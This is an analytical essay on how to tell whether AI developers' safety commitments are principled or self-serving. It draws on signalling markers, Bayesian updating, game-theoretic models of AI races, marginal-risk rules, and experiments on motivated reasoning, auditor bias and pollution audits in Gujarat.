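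*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to tests of AI agents and found a more basic problem. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main metric, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Three agent benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. This is unsurprising because they test different behaviour, but it lets a developer choose a flattering score after seeing all the results.

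### Six markers

The following markers apply the same reasoning to a company's conduct. A principled company is more likely to show each one than a rationalising company is, but a company can fake any of them.

**The company stated the rule before the case arose.** People who don't yet know how their own model will score cannot easily design a threshold around that score. Outsiders can also compare the rule with what the company later does. The simplest way to fake this is to write a rule so vague that any decision complies with it, or to set a threshold so high that no model will reach it soon. A company can also wait until internal tests show that its next model will pass, then publish the rule before release so that it looks early to the public. The rule therefore needs to predate the first internal results, not just the release.

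**The company gave something up to follow the rule.** As in Spence's example, the sacrifice has to be one that a company with other motives would have avoided. Companies can fake a sacrifice by attributing a technical delay to safety, or by counting lost revenue from a product with few buyers. The absence of a sacrifice is harder to interpret, because a careful company might prepare its safeguards early enough never to need a delay, and Rosenstock notes that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success.

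**Revisions go in both directions and do not cluster before releases.** Evidence about danger should sometimes be worse than expected and sometimes better, and a launch date doesn't affect how dangerous a model is. Mowshowitz argues that the bar for loosening a rule should be especially high when a decision is pending, because people rationalise when they are rushing to release. A company could hide a trend towards looser rules by tightening several that never affect it and loosening the one that does, or hide the timing by making the change a few months early. Clustering can also be innocent, because a company is most likely to discover that a rule is badly written when it tests a new model.

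**The company applies the same standard to itself and to its rivals.** If a company justifies a release by its low marginal risk, it should accept that justification from a competitor too. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes such comparisons easier by covering both total and marginal risk, which Mowshowitz approves of. But a consistently applied standard can still be self-serving. For example, a company with excellent security and weak monitoring may sincerely propose judging everyone on security. Some differences in treatment are also fair, because the first model with a dangerous ability adds more risk than the fifth.

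**The company discloses facts against its own interest.** Someone defending a decision already made has a reason to leave out awkward evidence. Mowshowitz thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading its report because the company had revealed alarming facts it could have withheld, though he assumed it had not left out the worst of them. The need for such assumptions is why *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that outsiders must be able to check developers' claims.

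A company can also disclose bad news where few people will notice it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* finds that Anthropic reported some declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable declines. Some disclosures only appear to be against the company's interest. Announcing that a model is alarmingly good at hacking may attract customers, whereas admitting a failure to monitor it probably will not.

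**Someone else can overrule the company.** This marker is valuable because it does not depend on the company's motives. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about advanced AI, distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", which make breaking a promise difficult or impossible. An outside body that can block a release comes close to such a guarantee, but not if the company chooses and pays the overseers, controls what they see, or can replace them. When overseers don't use their powers, the reason can be unclear. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, could have requested an external review of the August report but did not. The trustees may have been satisfied or merely passive.

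### Combining the evidence

Odds are a convenient way to combine several markers. For each observation, an observer estimates how likely it would be if the company were principled and how likely if it were rationalising. The observer divides the first number by the second to get a likelihood ratio, then multiplies the current odds that the company is principled by that ratio to get the new odds.

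The numbers in this example are invented. An observer starts with 1:1 odds that a company's stance is principled, then sees the company make an easy pledge, accept a costly delay and loosen a rule just before a release.

| Observation | Likelihood if principled | Likelihood if rationalised | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability of "principled" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap pledge | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 1.125:1 | 53% |
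| Costly delay | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 5.6:1 | 85% |
| Rule loosened just before a release | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 1.9:1 | 65% |

The pledge is weak evidence because almost any company would make it. The observer treats the delay as strong evidence only because they think a rationalising company would rarely accept one. Suppose the observer learns that the company was waiting for new chips and so lost little by delaying. The likelihood that a rationalising company would delay might then be 0.4 instead of 0.1. The likelihood ratio for the delay falls from 5 to 1.25, the final odds fall to about 0.47:1, and the probability of "principled" drops from 65% to 32%.

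Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the observations are independent given the company's type, which they often aren't. If the company delayed the model only for as long as it took to rewrite the rule, the delay and the revision are one event. Leaving out the delay gives odds of 0.375:1, or 27%.

Dependence between the events can also favour the company. Perhaps it used the delay to run better tests and found that the rule was needlessly strict. A principled company with those results would be more likely to loosen the rule, say with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.2. The final odds are 4.7:1, or 82%. The same three headlines can support anything from 27% to 82%, depending on how the events were connected.

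The starting odds also matter. In the original example, someone who started at 1:3 against the company would end at a 38% probability that its stance is principled, while someone who started at 3:1 in its favour would end at 85%. They would still disagree, but both would have moved towards "principled", and they could say which likelihoods they dispute.

### When a company changes its mind

A loosened rule is the hardest evidence to interpret. The first frameworks dealt with models that nobody had yet built, so some of their rules were bound to be wrong. Mowshowitz, who generally wants companies to keep to their thresholds, accepts that they must sometimes relax them. If companies could never relax a rule, they would avoid writing strict ones.

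A change to a safety rule should rest on something the company has learned since it wrote the rule, either about the danger or about whether the rule works. Evidence that a safeguard stops fewer attacks than expected could justify a change, but lost customers could not, because the rule was meant to hold even when following it lost the company money.

News about competitors is harder to judge. A company may have adopted a strict rule partly to persuade others to follow, and if nobody does, it has learned that the rule is not achieving that aim. But the company could have foreseen competition when it made the promise, and if it always intended to keep the rule only if others did the same, it should have said so.

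A long series of policy revisions that all make release easier suggests that something besides evidence is driving them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a response to Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, quotes Yudkowsky asking people not to "always be surprised in the same direction". If a company puts a risk at 30% but expects its next tests to lower that figure on average, its estimate should already be lower. Rules that a company deliberately made too strict because it knew so little are an exception. They should loosen as it learns more, but the company needs to have announced the safety margin at the start.

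A company's policy can also drift through steps that each look reasonable. If the company compares each version only with the previous one, it may never notice how far it has moved from the original. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, worries about a "frog-boiling" effect when a company gives up fixed thresholds, with danger rising gradually and no single moment that sets off an alarm. The remedy is to compare the current rule with the first one and check whether anything now serves the old rule's purpose.

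Timing and openness also help distinguish the two. Mowshowitz believes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, but he credits it with announcing the change in advance, since quietly changing the policy just before a release would have been worse. He also says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. A company that loosens a rule could similarly name the test result that would make it restore the rule.

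Even when a company is justified in changing a promise, its next promise is weaker evidence of what it will do than the last one was, until someone other than the company can enforce it. Employees may have joined and critics may have softened their views because of the old promise, and they now know that the company will revise such promises when circumstances change.

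## What models of competition predict

A company will keep a promise that nobody enforces only if it still wants to when the time comes. Game theorists use formal models of a race to study when competitors would want to keep such promises. They specify what each competitor can choose and what it stands to gain or lose, then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. An influential early model predicts that competition will erode safety. In some models from 2026, rivals restrain each other under certain conditions.

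### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so a less capable team can compensate by taking fewer precautions.

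Only the winning team's precautions affect whether there is a disaster. That team succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0, it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

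Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

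When every team knows every capability, the outcome depends on the capability gap Δ between the two most capable teams. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then succeed with probability s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e, so the leader settles there.

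| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

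With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. A higher µ also always lowers it, because teams then differ so much in ability that cutting precautions rarely changes who wins. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability. In that case, weaker teams take more risks, but a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

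More surprisingly, the race in this model is never more dangerous when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they have some information. A team that knows nothing prepares for an average race, but a leader that sees a rival just behind knows that a small cut in precautions could decide the outcome. Knowing everyone's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, though the opposite is true when both µ and enmity are low.

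If the model is right, a leading developer's precautions depend on the size of its lead, regardless of its published policy. But much of the model's pessimism comes from assuming that teams choose their safety level only once and cannot watch rivals, respond to them or make agreements.

### When buyers, courts and regulators reward safety

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally compete by skipping safety work. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, attribute this to customers, liability law and regulation, which together make a drug company pay for much of the harm an unsafe product does. They expect all three pressures to be weaker for AI.

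Customers reward safety when they can judge it, either by inspecting a product before they buy it or by learning from its failures. They cannot inspect a neural network, and waiting for failures is dangerous if one could be catastrophic. Liability works when a court can trace the harm to a company that can afford to pay for it, which is difficult when the harm is spread thinly over society. Regulation works when regulators understand the technology, but a company can move to a country with looser rules.

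Askell and her co-authors mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, which they use as a worst case and don't believe is true. They also point out that being first may matter less than people assume, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If a company loses little by coming second, it has less reason to neglect safety.

### Two kinds of race

Whether a company will cooperate on safety depends on its payoffs and on how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate. Askell and colleagues write the condition as

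p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where p is the probability that the rival cooperates. The company gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it takes advantage of a cooperative rival, and d if neither cooperates. Cooperation becomes more attractive as p, a or b rises, or as c or d falls.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other shows it too. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the chance of disaster determines which of these games AI developers are in.

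In its model, two sides decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses W. If the builder loses control, both suffer a disaster worth D. When both race, each is equally likely to finish first. Let W be 10 and D be −90, so that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. With a 5% chance of losing control, the payoffs to companies A and B are:

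| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A promises to hold back if B will. If B does, A gains 5 by breaking the promise, and B knows this in advance. Trust can't solve this problem, so the companies need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than 5 for racing.

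With a 20% chance of losing control, the same model gives:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

This is an assurance game. If B holds back, A prefers to do so too, because winning is no longer worth the danger. A now wants to keep a promise to hold back if B does. Cooperation can still fail, since A would rather race than be the only one to hold back. A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 44% likely to do the same, according to the cooperation condition. The companies mainly need a way to check on each other.

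The game changes when the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + |D|), because the expected loss from disaster then outweighs the expected gain from winning. That threshold is 10% here, and would be 1% if disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good. A commenter on the post objects that winning might be worth far more to the people deciding, such as an executive who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing. If winning were as good as disaster is bad, the threshold would be 50%.

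The two companies may also disagree about the odds of disaster. One that puts them at 5% will race whatever the other does, and a more worried rival will race too if it knows this. Each developer makes its own estimate, and a flexible definition of safety gives it room to choose a convenient one. With these payoffs, a bias that lowers a company's estimate from 12% to 8% gives it enough reason to break a promise it would otherwise keep.

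*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It models AI development as a race to deploy first, and argues that because a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, its size does not affect any competitor's decision. In the two tables, if B races, A gains 9.5 or 8 by racing too, however bad a disaster would be. If B holds back, A's choice decides whether anyone takes the risk at all, so the size of the disaster matters a great deal. The argument therefore applies to companies that are sure their rivals will race, and a believable agreement would remove that certainty.

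### Races in which companies can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

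The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent joint restraint is not an equilibrium.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard is below the lower boundary, a firm earns more from racing than it could from permanent joint restraint. When it is above the upper boundary, the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Between the two, the same firms at the same hazard may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one example in this range, a leader that slows briefly while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, a small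 loss but enough to make a profit-maximising firm refuse to slow down.

These results change the conclusion of the 2013 model, because self-interested firms can sustain restraint without a government. Restraint is easier when safety progress is faster and firms are patient, so a company that needs quick returns would find it harder. Starting early also helps, because if capabilities are already far ahead of safety knowledge, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long that the leader prefers to keep racing.

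If firms can hide new capabilities for a time before deployment, one of them can build a lead before its rival reacts, so in the middle range joint restraint survives only if the delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's progress can increase the danger, but the teams in their model could not respond to what they learned. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can use this knowledge to punish a rival that speeds up. Publishing benchmark scores may therefore intensify a race, while letting rivals verify each other's restraint may slow it.

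Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the size of the effects in an illustrative scenario. Three labs begin with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule holds all three to the pace that best serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

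Gan explains the difference by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, delay costs only the interest on later profits, so the required reduction is 0.25%. A racing lab counts only its own third of the danger, which triples the requirement to 0.75%, and the risk of losing the market to a rival adds another 7.5%. The racing lab therefore requires a reduction of 8.25% for each month of delay, about 33 times as much as under the common rule.

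If only one of the three labs slows to the common pace, the others cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. If speed remains unregulated and every lab raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only to 54%.

### Promises that are best to make but not to keep

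A company receives many of the benefits of a safety promise when it makes the promise, but the cost of keeping it comes later, when a profitable model is ready and the safeguards are not. Suppose the promise brings benefits worth 40 now. The company will later lose 30 in sales if it keeps the promise, or 20 through a damaged reputation and departing staff if it breaks it. It does best by making the promise and then breaking it, for a net gain of 20 rather than the 10 it would get from keeping it.

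If everyone can see that a company would gain by breaking its promise, nobody believes the promise and the company gets nothing. If the company arranges a penalty of 35 for breaking the promise, it will keep its word, people can believe it, and it ends up with 10. A company can therefore gain by giving up its freedom to change its mind, and a refusal to do so is a reason to doubt its promise.

In the model Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn present in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms race when the number of competitors exceeds a critical level, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Commitment devices, which bind a firm to its earlier decision, can improve the outcome in some of the situations they study. Gan similarly concludes that a voluntary speed limit would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again once all had slowed to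 the common pace.

Companies can make a promise more credible by making it easier to keep, for example by preparing safeguards before a model needs them, or by giving themselves more to lose if they break it. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of industry self-regulation. The nuclear industry's scheme has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because the nuclear body works with a government regulator that can impose sanctions.

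Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats loses its rivals' future cooperation. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's results, both firms hold back until either departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. The threat works only if the firms would carry it out and value future cooperation enough to fear losing it. If progress becomes so fast that one company could gain a decisive lead, the race starts to resemble a game that the companies play only once, so promises are weakest during the most dangerous period.

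An agreement to pause can become harder to rely on even if everyone keeps it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower whose computing power keeps growing during a pause. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start, but less than 6 after two years of compliance by both. Inspectors would then have less than half as long to notice cheating, so checks that were adequate at the start may not be later.

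A broken promise also affects companies that did not make it. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Mowshowitz reported that some outsiders had stopped taking any developer's safety commitments seriously. In an assurance game, this kind of distrust lowers each company's estimate of its rivals' reliability, which may fall below the level at which holding back makes sense.

### The marginal-risk ratchet

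A company can also loosen its standards without breaking a promise if the promise limits only marginal risk. Suppose a new model may carry up to 10% more risk than the riskiest model already on the market, and companies always use the full allowance. After n releases, the permitted risk is 1.1ⁿ times the starting level.

| Releases | Permitted risk per model, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times |
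| 5 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 2.6 times |
| 20 | 6.7 times |

If five companies take turns, each has released only two models by the tenth step and can truthfully say that it stayed within 10% of a competitor both times. The table gives the risk of a single model, but if the original and its ten successors all stay in use, and their risks are small and independent, the combined risk is about 18.5 times that of the original.

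*Marginal Risk is BS*, a blog post, points out that if a rule limits the added risk of each release, a developer can get around it by dividing a large increase into smaller releases. The rule doesn't limit the number of releases in a year.

Permitted risk can rise faster if companies overestimate how risky their rivals' models are. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, found that at least six developers' frameworks refer in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors. To apply such a rule, a company has to judge a rival's model from outside. It may overestimate the risk because it believes an exaggerated press release about the model's abilities or doesn't know about safeguards that the rival keeps confidential. If each company in the example overestimated the risk of the riskiest model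 by just 5%, the permitted risk after ten releases would be 4.2 times its starting level instead of 2.6 times. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, prevents this compounding as long as nobody changes it.

Developers reply that restraint by one company may change total risk very little. If a rival already offers the same dangerous help without safeguards, an attacker will use the rival's model. A comment on *Marginal Risk is BS* gives an example in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever does so first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of doom is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third could withdraw and barely change the risk.

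One developer's withdrawal removes a larger share of the total risk when each project is less dangerous. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is just under 3%, and if one withdraws, it falls by about a third. In Gan's scenario, which lies between these cases, one lab's restraint lowers the risk from 75% to 57%.

The reply is strongest when the rival's model gives the same help to the same people and the rival would not change course in response. It is weaker for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. Williams and colleagues add that someone may be able to do more damage with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. A rule that binds all companies could also achieve a lot even where one company's restraint would achieve little. The brief draws a comparison with airlines, which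 could hardly persuade a regulator to relax their safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### Assumed inputs

Modelers choose the inputs, so the percentages are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic, or how much more ability matters than corner-cutting. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18-month race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, then calculated how strong competition would have to be for them to choose that. The model therefore cannot show that competition is why real labs move as fast as they do.

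The results depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%, and competition for the market accounts for 44% of the gap on average instead of 65%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of competition in the model produces the assumed speed.

The models also leave out things that matter to a business. Gan's model ignores revenue from services, so labs that spend 25% of their computing power on safety put the other 75% into research and none into serving customers. Fudenberg and Koh treat safety progress as outside the firms' control and count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would find it easier to hold back.

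Several models, built in different ways, predict that more competitors usually mean more danger. The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. But the models also tend to assume that precautions slow a company down, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. That assumption may not hold where safety work makes a product more useful.

Experiments can test whether people behave as the models assume. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two players, acting as companies, choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The safe choice costs money and moves a player forward 1 step. The unsafe choice moves them 1.5 steps but increases their risk of a setback if they win. Neither player knows when the race will end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race of this kind and found that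 participants responded to their opponent's previous choice, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain this. The participants were not running companies, but the result suggests that a developer losing ground to its rivals is the one most likely to abandon a promise.

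## What experiments show about interest and judgement

In one of the race models, a slightly lower estimate of the chance of disaster is enough to make a company break its promise. This can happen without anyone lying, because people engaged in motivated reasoning reach the conclusion they want while believing that they are following the evidence. Researchers study motivated reasoning by giving people the same facts but different stakes, then comparing their judgements.

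### The same file read from two sides

In one early experiment, people thought on average that $35.24 was fair pay for their own ten hours' work, but that $30.29 was fair for another participant's. People also favour themselves when the evidence is more complicated. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of people negotiated the settlement of a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same case file. Pairs who knew their roles while reading it failed to settle more often than pairs who did not.

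In a related experiment with undergraduates and law students, each side's prediction of what the claim was worth and its idea of a fair settlement were biased in its own favour. The larger the bias, the more likely the talks were to fail. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people giving more weight to the facts that help their side.

Negotiators' bias about what is fair appears even when it hurts them, which suggests they aren't only pretending to get a better deal. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, ran a bargaining game in which failure to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money, and negotiators' views of a fair outcome still favoured themselves.

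Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the lawsuit experiment in a computer laboratory and got results "largely in line" with the original.

### Vague criteria

People making a judgement often want to consider a factor they know they shouldn't, as well as the one they should. *Elastic Justification* (Hsee, 1996) proposed that the improper factor has more influence when the proper one is vague. The vagueness lets people choose the tempting option and still feel that they have applied the proper factor.

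Suppose a company may release a model only if it gives novices no "significant" help with a biological weapon, and in a trial, novices who use the model do somewhat better than those who don't. Staff who want to launch can honestly decide that the difference isn't significant. This would be harder if the rule set a maximum difference and specified how to measure it.

*Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) gives a formal account of the same process. A person who wants to act for an unacceptable reason looks for principles and beliefs that would make the act acceptable, and may then act without holding them. Such a person would not follow the same principles in other contexts. This is why one marker of a principled stance is that a company accepts its own justification when a rival uses it.

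Interest also affects how people judge the rules themselves. Researchers including the economist George Loewenstein found that physicians were biased when they assessed policies meant to regulate their own conduct, and that financial planners showed a similar but stronger bias (Medical Xpress, 2012). In Carnegie Mellon University's account of the study, Loewenstein notes that both industries have generally made their own rules. AI developers have done the same, so they may be biased when they draft a threshold as well as when they apply it.

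### Auditors and their clients

Karpf compared embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment with 139 auditors who had recently left Andersen for a Big Four accounting firm. Each auditor read five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer and a company's proposed accounts stretched accepted practice. Half were told that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor.

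Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, but it came from a few words in a questionnaire, with no real client or fee. The auditors even had a warning, because the title of their consent form included "Auditor independence and bias". Their own valuations also leaned towards the company that had hired them, but not by a statistically significant amount.

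The researchers then tested whether people could set a role aside when they had a reason to. They put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents each gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million set by a panel of professors.

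The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Neither group had anything to gain by exaggerating in private, so they apparently believed their figures. Both groups knew that their roles had affected their estimates, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought the role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

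The agents' private estimates did not differ significantly between the three pay schemes, although the researchers had expected pay to affect the size of the bias. Some agents received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would give them further work. With only 56 agents spread over two roles and three pay schemes, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

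Pay did change the public advice. Agents hoping for further work endorsed their client's valuation without changes only 17% of the time, compared with about half in the other groups. Two-thirds of the changes they proposed made the valuation more extreme in the client's favour, so an adviser can often disagree with a client and still be partisan.

A third experiment, with another 112 people and flat fees for all agents, varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and some chatted with them first. The sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), but closeness made no significant difference. The agents were also overconfident, as 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% were right.

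People may be able to judge impartially after giving up a stake. In another bargaining experiment, participants who had first been negotiators later served as neutral arbitrators, and their rulings did not depend on which negotiating position they had held. But those who arbitrated first and then acquired a stake strayed further from the impartial split than people who had never arbitrated.

**Warnings and disclosure.** In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, who often don't notice. Telling people to be objective is unlikely to help much if they don't notice the effect. Disclosing the conflict may even make the bias worse. Decision Science News describes work by Daylian Cain, Don Moore and Loewenstein, who argue that advisers who have disclosed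 a conflict may feel morally licensed to give more biased advice. Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* explains that recipients may not correct for this, because bad advice keeps its influence once they have heard it. However, Babcock and Loewenstein report that debiasing negotiators can reduce the number of failed talks.

### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

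Auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

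- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Payment:** a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Checking:** staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks and without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

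The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants still audited under the old rules, to check how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but when the colleges repeated the readings, 59% were over it. Auditors had also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where a reading complies without looking suspiciously low. Only 19% belonged there.

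Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 6%.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The result therefore can't be explained by better auditors signing up for the better-paid work. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and reported it more honestly when the plant was no longer their customer.

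The plants also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than in the comparison group, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

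The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. Honest auditing improved behaviour where a serious penalty was likely to follow. When the regulator acted on pollution over ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when pollution was just above the limit.

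Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, though there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and some auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a surprise check there. The researchers think the parts depend on each other. Auditors known for leniency would still win customers without random assignment, and an auditor could keep the higher fee and change nothing if nobody checked the work. The researchers also warn that the checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

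### Why pay for accuracy worked in one case and not the other

Rewards for accuracy did not remove the bias among Moore's agents, but they probably helped in Gujarat. One difference is that many Gujarat auditors were knowingly inventing readings, which people can stop doing when it no longer pays. Moore's agents believed their own estimates, so they could not simply choose to stop being biased.

The vagueness of the task also matters. An auditor can compare one team's measurement of the particles from a chimney with a second team's, but nobody can measure the true value of a private company this way, and the agents got no feedback on their estimates. Both studies fit Hsee's idea that a precise criterion leaves less room for other motives.

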